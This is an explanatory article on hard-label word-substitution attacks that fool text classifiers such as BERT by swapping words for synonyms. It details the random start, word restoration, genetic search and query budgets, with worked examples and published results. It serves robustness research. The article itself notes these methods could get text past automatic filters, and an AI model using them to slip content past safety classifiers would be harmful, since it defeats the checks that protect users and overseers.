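# Hard-label word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

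## What the attacker sees, what may be changed and what counts as success

A hard-label word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker sees only the predicted class. Researchers use these attacks mostly to test how fragile classifiers are, though they could also help someone get a text past an automatic filter. Much of the work builds on the genetic search in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020; published at AAAI 2021). Other papers call that attack HLBB, HLGA or HLA. *HQA-Attack* (2024) counts it as the first hard-label attack on text, although *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also lists Saxena's TextDecepter, from 2020.

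### Two tasks and the adversarial example

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. For example, a film-review classifier given "Highly watchable stuff" returns "positive". Textual entailment means classifying a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the matter open (labelled "neutral"). For the premise "A portion of the nation's income is saved by allowing for capital investment" and the hypothesis "The nation's income is divided into portions", the expected label is entailment.

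Maheshwary and colleagues got BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, to misclassify both. Changing "Highly" to "Exceedingly" changed its prediction for the review to negative, and changing "portions" to "fractions" changed its prediction for the other example from entailment to neutral. Each altered text is an adversarial example, which means that the victim model (the classifier under attack) misclassifies it after classifying the original correctly.

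This definition makes sense only if the right answer stays the same, and sometimes it changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) gives the premise "a kid with red hat is running", from which the hypothesis "a kid is running" follows. If "girl" replaces "kid" in the hypothesis, it no longer follows, so a model that answers "neutral" is correct. A swap like that usually leaves a sentiment label unchanged, but replacing one noun can change an entailment label. Attackers therefore restrict which words may replace which, and most evaluations also penalise or cap the number of changes.

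### What the attacker sees

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the output. HotFlip, an early white-box attack, flips the character that most increases the model's error. In the soft-label setting, the attacker can only submit texts and see the probability or score the model returns for each class. In the hard-label setting, the model returns only the predicted class. Maheshwary and colleagues also bar the attacker from using training data or substitute models, which would let the attacker practise on a copy.

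The argument for studying the hard-label setting is that it is realistic. Users reach deployed models through programming interfaces, and *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues) argues that they get neither gradients nor class probabilities. The attacker needs the victim model only for its labels. Word vectors, a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder all run on the attacker's own machine, so finding synonyms and scoring how close two texts are takes no queries.

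TextFooler, the soft-label attack of Jin and colleagues, shows what goes missing with the scores. It starts by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the score of the correct class falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ)

Here F_y is the model's score for the correct label y. If the deletion changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. The attacker sorts the words by the formula's result, drops stop words such as "the", and works down the list, trying the permitted synonyms for each word. If any synonyms flip the label, the attacker takes the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. If none do, the attacker keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on.

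Suppose a model gives a review a 0.97 probability of being positive, 0.95 without the word "stuff" and 0.62 without "watchable". These scores show that "watchable" is the word to attack. But an attacker who sees only labels gets "positive" all three times, so both words get an importance of zero and can't be ranked. The rule for choosing among synonyms fails in the same way.

An ablation by Jin and colleagues gives an idea of how much an attack weakens without the model's scores. They attacked BERT by changing words chosen at random instead of by importance, and held the share of changed words fixed. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% with random choice and 11.5% with the importance ranking. The figures were 80.8% and 12.5% on news topics, and 59.2% and 4.0% on an entailment set. These gaps understate the loss, because the random version still used scores to pick the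 synonyms.

Ye and colleagues ran TextFooler on labels alone, with 1,000 queries per text against BERT. Its adversarial film reviews had 16.3% of their words changed, compared with 14.5% for HLBB and 11.9% for their own attack, TextHoaxer. The gap between TextFooler and HLBB is smaller than the ablation would suggest, probably because Ye and colleagues gave every method the same starting text, which the model already misclassified, so TextFooler didn't have to find one itself.

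The difficulty, as Yu and colleagues note, is that changing a word in a correctly classified text usually leaves the label unchanged. Swapping words in an adversarial example, however, easily restores the correct label, so querying variants of an adversarial example is much more likely to give the attacker useful information. This is a good reason to begin, as most hard-label attacks do, with a text altered at random until its label flips.

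### Which words may replace which

Each word in the text has a synonym set, the list of words that may replace it. Nearly all of these attacks build the sets from word vectors, which represent words as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, with related words close together. Ordinary word vectors are unsafe for this purpose because software learns them from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "east" and "west" appear in almost identical sentences. In GloVe, a standard collection, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with "inexpensive" would change the meaning of the text, so the classifier would be right to change the label.

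The usual remedy comes from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. They take existing vectors and shift them to reduce a cost with three parts. Writing d for distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the parts are:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which is a penalty until the two vectors stand at right angles;
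- for each pair of known synonyms, d itself, which pulls the two together;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours at the outset, max(0, new d − old d), which keeps the shifts from tearing up what the vectors had already captured.

Two lexical databases, PPDB and WordNet, supply 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The three parts have equal weight, and the procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test of how well vectors match human judgements of similarity, the best counter-fitted vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.74, up from 0.69, compared with an average of 0.78 for a single human annotator.

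Counter-fitting leaves some errors in place. Among the worst errors that Mrkšić and colleagues list for their starting vectors, "groom" and "bride" are still too close after counter-fitting, as are "dinner" and "breakfast". Every word also has nearest neighbours, even if it has no real synonyms. The neighbours listed for "British" after counter-fitting are "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain".

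Attackers therefore add filters. Maheshwary and colleagues take the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and discard those whose part of speech differs from the original word's, which would remove "afford" as a substitute for "expensive". Jin and colleagues also take up to 50, but they require a cosine similarity above 0.7 and check each altered sentence against a threshold of overall similarity. Bad swaps still get through because a word has only one vector for all its senses. In one of their examples, "testify" replaces "shows" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Yu and colleagues allow only four synonyms per word, which makes the swaps safer and the attack harder to carry out.

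If each of 20 words has 50 synonyms, there are up to 51²⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁴. Of these, 1,000 change only one word. Excluding stop words and applying filters reduces these numbers, but an attacker still can't try every text.

### The optimisation problem

Write x for the original text, x' for an altered one, f for the victim model and Sim for a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The attacker wants to

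maximise Sim(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x),

where every word of x' is either the original word or a member of its synonym set. Maheshwary and colleagues also write this as a single quantity to maximise, Sim(x, x') + δ, where δ is zero if the label has changed and minus infinity if it has not.

This δ is a step function, which makes the problem hard to optimise. Optimisation methods generally make a small change, check whether the result improved and continue in the direction that helped. In the soft-label setting this works on the constraint, because a swap that lowers the correct label's score from 0.97 to 0.91 is progress even though the label is the same. In the hard-label setting the constraint is unsatisfied at 0.97, at 0.91 and at 0.51, and is satisfied only once the text crosses the decision boundary, the divide between texts given the original label and texts given another. The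 function is flat on either side of the boundary, so there is no slope to follow, and δ has the same value for a text one swap short of success as for the untouched original.

The other half of the problem is much easier, because Sim varies from text to text and the attacker can compute it without querying the victim model. Once the attacker has any adversarial example, even one with a low Sim, they can improve it by proposing a change that raises Sim, asking the victim model for one label, and keeping the change if the text is still misclassified. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes existing hard-label attacks as having these two stages, finding an adversarial example and then improving it.

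Yu and colleagues pose the problem differently. They minimise the share of changed words,

d(x, x') = (1/n) × (number of positions i where wᵢ' ≠ wᵢ), subject to f(x') ≠ f(x),

where n is the number of words in the text. This objective needs no sentence encoder, which makes an attack faster, but it treats a near-perfect synonym and a clumsy one as equally costly.

In Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler, the share of changed words was closely related to similarity, with a linear fit giving an R² of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. The relationship is looser across different attacks. On long film reviews with BERT as the victim, Yu and colleagues report that TextHacker changed fewer words than TextHoaxer (3.4% against 5.1%) but had a lower similarity score (82.3% against 85.8%). Each attack did better on the measure it optimised, or at least weighted more heavily.

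Later formulations mix the two. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) maximises a weighted sum in which fewer changed words count for 0.50, similarity for 0.25, and grammar and fluency for the rest. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) counts a text as adversarial if it flips the label, stays above a set similarity, and keeps within set limits on the share of words changed and the number of queries.

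### What counts as success

The perturbation rate is the share of words that differ from the original, the same d as above. Many papers cap it. Maheshwary and colleagues discard adversarial examples above 25%, and Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only below 25%. In a short text, a single substitution can reach these limits. One of the three words in "Exceedingly watchable stuff" is changed, which puts it over both. If the full stop counts as a token, as it does in many text-processing tools, the rate is exactly 25%, which Maheshwary and colleagues would accept and Yu and colleagues would not.

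Most of these papers measure semantic similarity as the cosine between the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) vectors of the original and altered texts. The score depends on the length of the text as well as on the swaps. HLBB's adversarial examples against BERT averaged 0.89 on long film reviews and 0.45 on an entailment set, and Jin and colleagues found the measure more stable for texts longer than ten words. A high score may not mean that the text has kept its meaning.

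The query budget is the number of times the attacker may ask the victim model for a label per text. Services charge for queries and may block a user who sends hundreds of near-identical texts. Yu and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per text for classification and 500 for entailment, Ye and colleagues mostly allow 1,000, and Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, allow only 100. Guo and colleagues scale the budget to the texts and to the number of queries TextFooler uses on average. For short film reviews, where TextFooler averages 110 queries, they test budgets of 50, 100 and 150. For long ones, where it averages 733, they test 400, 700 and 1,000. They count the queries spent on finding the first adversarial example, which is fair because the victim's owner would count them too.

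After-attack accuracy is the victim model's accuracy once the attacker has put an adversarial example in place of each text for which one turned up. Lower means a stronger attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within the paper's limits. If both figures rest on the same limits, one gives the other:

success rate = 1 − (after-attack accuracy ÷ original accuracy)

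BERT classified 86.0% of short film reviews correctly before HLBB and 7.4% after it, which makes a success rate of about 91%.

Neither number can be interpreted without the limits it was measured under. For HLBB against BERT on Yelp reviews, the figures of Maheshwary and colleagues work out to a success rate of about 95%, with a 25% cap and no fixed query budget. Guo and colleagues report 97% with only 200 queries, but the texts at that point had 34% of their words changed. Liang and colleagues report 6.4% with 100 queries and a base limit of 10% on changed words. The gap between 6.4% and 97% comes mainly from differences in what the experimenters counted as a success.

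Ye and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting every attack from the same random adversarial example. This guarantees that all methods have the same after-attack accuracy, so they differ only in how few words they change and how similar the text stays to the original.

### The usual datasets and victim models

Seven datasets recur. The figures below are those of Maheshwary and colleagues, with length as the average number of words.

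| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment of film reviews, one sentence each | 2 | 20 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 |
| AG News | Topic of news items | 4 | 43 |
| Yahoo | Topic of questions with their top answers | 10 | 150 |
| SNLI | Entailment, drawn from image captions | 3 | 8 |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | Entailment, drawn from speech, fiction and government reports | 3 | 10 |

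The lengths vary a little between papers. Jin and colleagues give 11 or 12 for the two versions of MNLI, a matched one with the same kinds of text as the training data and a mismatched one with other kinds. Liang and colleagues give 18 for MR, 133 for Yelp and 20 for SNLI. The published examples alter only the hypothesis, so the SNLI figures probably differ because one is for the hypothesis alone and the other is for the pair.

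Longer texts allow more word swaps but are harder to search. One swap changes 12.5% of an eight-word hypothesis and under 0.5% of an IMDB review, so any cap on the percentage of words changed allows far more swaps in the review. At 50 synonyms per word, an IMDB review has over 10,000 single-word variants, and an attacker with a budget of a few hundred queries can test only a small fraction of them.

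Maheshwary and colleagues attack the same 1,000 test texts per dataset as Jin and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues reuse them. This makes the early papers easier to compare than is usual in this field. Guo and colleagues draw their own 500 texts.

Three victim models are standard for classification. WordCNN is a convolutional network that slides windows of three, four and five words along the text. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. Both start from 200-dimensional GloVe vectors. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and is pretrained on a large body of text before it is fine-tuned for a particular task. For entailment, the usual victims are BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM.

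BERT is the most accurate of the three classifiers on MR, at 86.0% against 80.7% for WordLSTM and 78.0% for WordCNN, and also the hardest to fool. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5% and that of the other two to about 3%. Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally harder to attack across their datasets. All three classifiers are small and old by the standards of 2026. Recent papers add language models such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, LLaMA 2 and a version of GPT-4o, but the older three are still the usual basis for comparison because nearly every attack since 2021 has results on them.

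## Random synonym changes and the restoring of original words

Most hard-label attacks start with the same two steps. First, the attacker replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, which gives an adversarial example with far more changes than it needs. Then the attacker restores as many original words as possible while keeping the label flipped. The attacks differ mainly in what they do next, such as the genetic search in HLBB. A few, including PivotAttack by Liang and colleagues, don't start from random changes.

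### The random start

In HLBB, the attacker picks 30% of the positions in the text at random and goes through them one by one, replacing each word with a random member of its synonym set and querying the victim model for a label after each replacement. The step ends as soon as the label changes. If it never changes, the attacker has no adversarial example to improve.

Ye and colleagues explain in *TextHoaxer* that attackers of image classifiers usually add more and more random noise to a picture until the classifier gets it wrong. Random synonyms serve the same purpose in text, but each has to stay close in meaning to the word it replaces.

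Maheshwary and colleagues tested whether this restriction matters by letting the start use any word in the vocabulary. Against BERT, the final adversarial examples then had 18.0% of their words changed on MR, compared with 10.7% when the start used synonyms. The rates were 15.3% and 6.7% on Yelp, and 3.7% and 3.1% on IMDB. Similarity fell by 0.14 on MR and by 0.08 on the other two. (The paper's text gives the average increase in the perturbation rate as 2.4%, but the increases here average 5.5 percentage points.) Even a full search therefore does not make up for a bad start, probably because a random word can flip the label by changing what the sentence means. If no synonym of the original word also flips the label, the attack has to keep the random word.

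### Do later attacks keep the 30% cap?

Later attacks that use HLBB's start apparently don't keep every starting text under a 30% cap on changed words. In *LeapAttack* (2022), Ye, Chen and colleagues describe the start as replacing words until an adversarial example turns up, with no limit. Their starting texts against WordCNN had on average between 31.3% (IMDB) and 43.9% (AG News) of their words changed, so some texts must have exceeded 30%. *HQA-Attack* reports almost the same range, 31.0% to 43.5%, on the same five datasets and the same type of victim model.

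*SSPAttack* (2023), by Liu, Xu and colleagues, replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it too continues until the label flips. Guo and colleagues don't mention a cap on the number of words replaced either, and their results for HLBB rule one out. After 100 queries per text against BERT on AG News, HLBB's adversarial examples had 39.3% of their words changed. HLBB never changes a word that was unchanged in the starting text, so the starting texts must have had at least that share of their words changed.

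Even Maheshwary and colleagues report starting texts on SNLI with an average of 34.6% of words changed, which is above their own limit of 30%. This is probably due to rounding, since SNLI hypotheses average eight words, 30% of eight is 2.4, and rounding up to three words gives 37.5%.

The missing cap may not be the only reason the starting texts contain so many changes. HLBB's published algorithm checks the label after every replacement, but an attacker could instead replace all eligible words together and check the label once. That would use fewer queries but leave many more changes to undo. The later descriptions are too brief to tell which method the experimenters used.

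### The restoration step

The attacker now has a misclassified text with too many changes. In image attacks, the next step is usually a binary search, in which the attacker checks the label of the picture halfway between the original and the altered one, then keeps halving the interval until the picture is almost on the decision boundary. Ye and colleagues point out in *LeapAttack* that this fails for text, because there is no word halfway between "great" and "tremendous". Text attacks instead restore original words, and each restored word brings the text closer to the original and usually closer to the boundary.

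HLBB does this in two passes:

1. For each changed word, the attacker puts the original back, leaves all the other changes in place and asks for a label. If the text is no longer misclassified, the attacker drops that word from the list. If it is still misclassified, the attacker computes its similarity to the original text.
2. The attacker sorts the surviving restorations by similarity, highest first, and applies them cumulatively in that order, asking for a label each time. The first restoration that brings back the correct label ends the pass, and the attacker undoes it.

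The second pass is necessary because two restorations can each be harmless alone and still bring back the correct label together. (A sentence in the HLBB paper has the attacker restore words "until" the text is adversarial, which it already is. The paper's pseudocode has the rule given here.)

The cost is easy to bound. Suppose the label flips at the k-th replacement, with one query per replacement. The first pass takes another k queries. The word replaced last always fails that pass, since restoring it recreates the text from just before the flip. At most k − 1 words are left for the second pass, so the total is at most

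k + k + (k − 1) = 3k − 1 queries.

With the 30% cap, k is at most 6 for a 20-word film review, and the total is at most 17 queries. For a 215-word IMDB review, k can reach 64 and the total 191 queries, nearly half the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues allow for IMDB. Computing the similarity scores takes no queries.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the attacker ranks the words only once, although every restoration changes the text on which the scores were based. *HQA-Attack* therefore re-ranks after each restoration, but the amount of work can then grow with the square of the number of changed words. Second, the attacker stops at the first failure, even if some words further down the list could have been restored safely. LeapAttack and SSPAttack partly compensate by repeating the restoration step in every round of their search, so a word skipped in one round can be restored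 in the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy victim model adds up a weight for each word in a review, subtracts 1.4 and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero. In the review "A great film with a moving story", "great" has weight 2, "moving" has weight 1 and the other words have weight 0. The result is 1.6, so the model classifies the review as positive.

The attacker knows none of these weights. The random draw gives "tremendous" (0.5) for "great", "flick" (−0.5) for "film", "touching" (0.3) for "moving" and "tale" (−0.2) for "story". The attacker replaces "story" first, then "film", "moving" and "great". There is no cap. Suppose the sentence encoder ranks restoring "story" highest, then "moving", then "film". The attacker sees only the last column of this table.

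| Query | Step | Text | Sum of weights | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | A great film with a moving tale | 2.8 | positive |
| 2 | Start | A great flick with a moving tale | 2.3 | positive |
| 3 | Start | A great flick with a touching tale | 1.6 | positive |
| 4 | Start | A tremendous flick with a touching tale | 0.1 | negative |
| 5 | Try "story" alone | A tremendous flick with a touching story | 0.3 | negative |
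| 6 | Try "film" alone | A tremendous film with a touching tale | 0.6 | negative |
| 7 | Try "moving" alone | A tremendous flick with a moving tale | 0.8 | negative |
| 8 | Try "great" alone | A great flick with a touching tale | 1.6 | positive |
| 9 | Restore "story" | A tremendous flick with a touching story | 0.3 | negative |
| 10 | Restore "moving" too | A tremendous flick with a moving story | 1.0 | negative |
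| 11 | Restore "film" too | A tremendous film with a moving story | 1.5 | positive |

The label flips at the fourth query, with four of the seven words changed. Restoring "story", "film" or "moving" alone keeps the flipped label, but restoring all three together does not. The original label returns at query 11, when the attacker restores "film", so the attacker changes that word back to "flick" and ends with "A tremendous flick with a moving story".

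That makes 11 queries, or 3k − 1 with k = 4. Two are redundant, because query 8 repeats the text of query 3 and query 9 repeats that of query 5, so an attacker who stores the answers needs only nine. First checking that the victim model classifies the original correctly would add one query to either count.

Two of the seven words are still different, a perturbation rate of 29%, so HLBB would discard this text for exceeding its 25% limit. Restoring the words in a different order wouldn't help, because whichever of "story", "moving" and "film" is tried last brings the sum to 1.5 and fails. The ranking therefore decides only which substitute remains along with "tremendous". None of the four substitutes flips the label by itself, so at least two changes are needed with these words.

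To do better, the attacker needs a different synonym. Replacing "tremendous" with "fine" (0.3) gives "A fine flick with a moving story", which has a sum of 0.8 and is still negative. The attacker can then restore "film", because "A fine film with a moving story" has a sum of 1.3, just under the threshold. Only one word now differs from the original, so the rate is 14%. Testing these two texts takes two more queries if the attacker happens to try "fine" first, but a synonym set may hold 50 words. Restoration can only undo the initial random changes, so it can miss the best text when one of those changes used the wrong synonym. The later stages of the attacks are largely meant to find words like "fine" without trying the whole set.

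HLBB's cap might have stopped this attack at the start. Thirty percent of seven words is 2.1, so an attacker who rounds down can change at most two words at that stage. The four words with synonyms form six possible pairs, and only the three that include "great" flip the label. The table changes "story" and "film" first, so the start would have failed after two queries.

### Why a shared start gives the same success rate

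Once the start has produced an adversarial example, an attack in this family always returns a misclassified text, though it may try correctly classified ones along the way. Every method that continues from the same start therefore succeeds on the texts where the start succeeded, at worst by returning the starting example unimproved, and fails on the rest because it has no example to improve. The start thus determines the success rate, provided that success requires only a flipped label.

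All seven methods compared in the LeapAttack experiments cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.0% to 1.0%, even though four were soft-label attacks adapted to use only labels. Liu and colleagues report the same 1.0% for all six methods they compared. This figure measures how easily random synonyms fool BERT, so it cannot be used to rank the attacks.

Ye and colleagues write in *LeapAttack* that the uncapped start "guarantees to find the upper bound" of the success rate. This is true for the methods that share the start, but not for word substitution in general, because a random draw tests only a few of the possible synonym combinations and another draw may succeed where the first failed. Results from Guo and colleagues also suggest this. Against BERT on AG News, the success rate shared by the hard-label attacks rose from 78.0% with 100 queries per text to 87.7% with 300. The news items average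 43 words, so 100 queries are more than enough to replace every word of a typical item once, and the extra successes probably came from further random draws. On MR, the shared rate rose from 90.7% with 50 queries to 94.6% with 150.

*LimeAttack* lists this dependence on the start as a weakness of the earlier attacks, and capping the start makes it worse. With its capped start and 25% limit on finished texts, HLBB reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4% on MR and 8.0% on Yahoo. With the uncapped start in the LeapAttack experiments, accuracy fell to 1.0% and 0.5%. On Yelp, however, both papers report 5.2%, so the limits don't always matter.

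Attacks that start from the same altered text can still have different success rates if the experimenters also set limits on changed words, similarity and queries, as Chen and colleagues do. For example, two attacks could start from a text with 40% of its words changed, and only the one that brings the text within the other limits before running out of queries would succeed.

### How many changes restoration removes

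Maheshwary and colleagues measured HLBB's adversarial examples against BERT straight after the start, and again after restoration with no genetic search:

| Dataset | Words changed after the start | Words changed after restoration | Similarity after the start | Similarity after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20.1% | 6.0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 24.3% | 9.7% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| SNLI | 34.6% | 21.0% | 0.22 | 0.26 |

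Restoring original words reduces the number of changed words in an IMDB review of average length from about 43 to 13, using at most two queries per changed word. Most of the random changes were not needed to flip the label. On SNLI, the step reduces the changed words in an average hypothesis from 2.8 to 1.7. An adversarial example needs at least one change, so there was little to remove. Similarity on SNLI hardly changes, which suggests that the remaining swaps do most of the harm to the meaning, at least as the sentence encoder scores it.

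LeapAttack and HQA-Attack report the opposite test, which removes only the restoration step from the attack. The numbers below are the percentages of words changed, with WordCNN as the victim model.

| Dataset | LeapAttack: start | Without restoration | Full attack | HQA-Attack: start | Without restoration | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 38.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 39.2 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
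| AG News | 43.9 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Yahoo | 32.8 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 6.1 |
| Yelp | 39.0 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 38.6 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| IMDB | 31.3 | 13.6 | 2.9 | 31.0 | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Removing the restoration step makes a difference of only one or two percentage points on MR, but it multiplies the number of changed words by about five on IMDB. Text length is the obvious explanation, since a random start changes about 67 words in an average IMDB review and only about eight in a 20-word sentence.

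The rates fall substantially even without the restoration step, because both attacks also drop changes in another way. HQA-Attack builds its next candidate by starting from the original text and inserting substitutes one at a time until the label flips, so it leaves out any that remain. LeapAttack also stops inserting substitutes once the text is adversarial. The middle columns therefore understate how much restoration would help an attack that doesn't stop early in this way.

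## Genetic search over synonyms in the 2021 attack

After restoration, the attacker has a misclassified text in which every remaining change is a random synonym, often a poor one. In HLBB's third stage, the attacker looks for better synonyms with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The attacker keeps a population of candidate texts and, in each round (a generation), scores each one's fitness, combines pairs into new candidates (crossover) and makes small changes to the results (mutation).

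### From class probability to similarity

Genetic algorithms had already worked in the soft-label setting. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) make 60 variants of the original text, each with one word changed. A variant's fitness is the probability that the victim model gives to the wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker draws parents in proportion to fitness. To mutate a text, the attacker picks a random word, takes its eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores highest in that context, and inserts the one that raises the target probability most. The search ends with the first text that gets the target label. On IMDB reviews limited to 100 words, the search succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 52% for applying the mutation step greedily without a population.

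When an attacker sees only labels, every variant has the same fitness until one flips the label, so the choice of parents is random. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore start the genetic search from a text that the victim model already misclassifies, which is where the earlier search ended, and use similarity to the original as the fitness. They use the label only to determine whether a candidate can stay in the population.

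Measuring similarity requires no queries to the classifier, but it takes computing time. Yu and colleagues report that HLBB and TextHoaxer, which both run the sentence encoder throughout the search, used seven times as much of the processor as TextHacker, which doesn't.

### Mutation, selection and crossover

The attacker first lists the positions that still hold a synonym after restoration. All other words stay as they are for the rest of the attack. Mutation at a listed position works as follows:

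1. The attacker puts the original word back and asks for a label. If the text is still misclassified, the original word stays and the mutation is over.
2. Otherwise, the attacker tries every word in the synonym set at that position, asks for a label each time, and discards the texts that get the correct label.
3. Of the texts left, the attacker keeps the one most similar to the original, as long as it is at least as similar as the text before the mutation.

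The attack creates its first population by mutating the restored text once at each listed position, so a text with two changed words starts with only two candidates, whatever the nominal population size.

In each generation, the most similar candidate passes unchanged into the next population. The attacker then draws two parents, where the probability of drawing a candidate c is

exp(Sim(x, c)) ÷ (the sum of exp(Sim(x, c')) over all candidates c').

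Parent selection favours similar texts only slightly. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is 1.35 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.6, because exp(0.3) is about 1.35. The search moves towards similar texts mostly through the mutation step and by carrying over the best candidate.

The same two parents produce all the children in that generation, whereas Alzantot and colleagues draw a new pair for each child. At each position, a child takes its word from one of the two parents at random. The attacker drops children that the classifier labels correctly, and apparently those less similar to the original than the best candidate so far. The attacker then mutates each surviving child at one position picked at random from the list, unless the child already has the original word there.

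Maheshwary and colleagues used a population size of 30 and allowed at most 100 generations and at most 25 mutations at any one position. They added the mutation limit to keep the search from settling on a local optimum, a text that no single permitted change improves even though a better one exists.

### The worked example continued

In the toy example, restoration ended with "A tremendous flick with a moving story". Its word weights sum to 1.0, and the victim model outputs "positive" only when the sum is above 1.4. Suppose "great" also has the synonyms "superb" (weight 0.8) and "fine" (0.3), and "film" also has "movie" (−0.2). The sentence encoder rates "superb" closest to "great", then "fine", then "tremendous", and it rates "movie" closer to "film" than "flick" is. It also gives "A tremendous movie" a higher similarity than "A superb flick". Every text in the table ends with "with a moving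 story".

| Step | Text | Sum | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutate "tremendous" | A great flick | 2.5 | positive | rejected |
| | A superb flick | 1.3 | negative | first candidate |
| | A fine flick | 0.8 | negative | less similar |
| Mutate "flick" | A tremendous film | 1.5 | positive | rejected |
| | A tremendous movie | 1.3 | negative | second candidate |
| Cross the two | A superb movie | 1.6 | positive | dropped |
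| Mutate "tremendous" in a copy of the second | A great movie | 2.8 | positive | rejected |
| | A superb movie | 1.6 | positive | rejected |
| | A fine movie | 1.1 | negative | kept |
| Mutate "movie", next generation | A fine film | 1.3 | negative | kept |

The search reaches "A fine film with a moving story", the one-word change that restoration missed. An attacker who kept only the first candidate would be stuck at a local optimum. With "superb" in place, both "film" and "movie" bring back the positive label, and the attacker would never replace "superb" with "fine" because "fine" is less similar. The search gets past this point because it also keeps the second candidate.

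### Where the queries go

One mutation with a 50-word synonym set takes up to 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for the synonyms. A full generation has 29 children, since the best candidate fills the thirtieth place. Each child needs one query after crossover and up to 51 during mutation, so the total is

29 × (1 + 51) = 1,508 queries.

Mutation uses about 98% of these queries. A hundred such generations would take 150,800 queries, but the limit of 25 mutations per position stops the search long before that. If the limit covers the whole population, each changed position can use at most 25 × 51 = 1,275 queries. An average IMDB review has about 13 changed words after restoration, which allows about 16,600 queries for mutation and up to 2,900 for crossover.

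Measured query counts are about half the maximum. In *LeapAttack*, Ye and colleagues ran HLBB against BERT until it converged, which took 10,004 queries per text on IMDB, 10,431 on Yelp, 7,137 on AG News, 6,263 on Yahoo and 1,905 on MR. In *TextLeak*, 胡 and 占 (2024) reran the attack on the same five datasets with three victim models and found an average of about 7,006 queries, close to the 7,148 average of the five BERT figures above. Counts below the maximum are expected, because the part-of-speech filter shrinks many synonym sets and a successful restoration ends a mutation after one query.

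The earlier genetic attack needs far fewer queries per generation, despite its larger population. Each of its mutations tests only four words, so a generation's 59 mutations and 60 fitness scores take about 300 queries.

In HLBB's published mutation procedure, the attacker queries all 50 variants and then ranks the misclassified ones by similarity. The attacker could get the same result with far fewer queries by scoring similarity first, discarding variants less similar than the current text, and querying the rest from most to least similar until one is misclassified.

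On very short texts, the genetic search may save few queries compared with trying every combination. Two changed positions with 50 synonyms each allow 51² = 2,601 texts, and the mutation limit allows 2,550 queries. With 13 changed positions there are about 10²² combinations, so some guided search is necessary.

### What the search adds to restoration

Maheshwary and colleagues ran the attack on BERT with either stage left out. The percentages are words changed.

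| Dataset | Restoration only | Genetic search only | Both | Similarity, restoration only | Similarity, genetic search only | Similarity, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 9.7% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| SNLI | 21.0% | 18.0% | 16.7% | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

In an IMDB review of average length, adding the genetic search to restoration reduces the number of changed words from about 13 to 7. In an SNLI hypothesis, it reduces the number only from 1.7 to 1.3, but similarity rises from 0.26 to 0.45. Much of the gain in similarity probably comes from swapping in closer synonyms at positions that have to stay changed, which restoration can't do.

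The genetic search alone also leaves fewer changed words than restoration alone on all three datasets. But it needs far more queries, taking thousands per IMDB review, while restoration takes at most two per changed word. Maheshwary and colleagues found that the genetic search was at least five times slower and usually ended in a local optimum if restoration was not run first.

A tight query budget can end the search before it completes one full generation, as happens with 1,000 queries per text and 50-word synonym sets. With that budget, HLBB changed 17.8% of the words in its adversarial examples against BERT on AG News, in the *TextHoaxer* experiments by Ye and colleagues. In the LeapAttack experiments, where the search ran to convergence, the figure was 12.8%.

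### Does the population waste queries?

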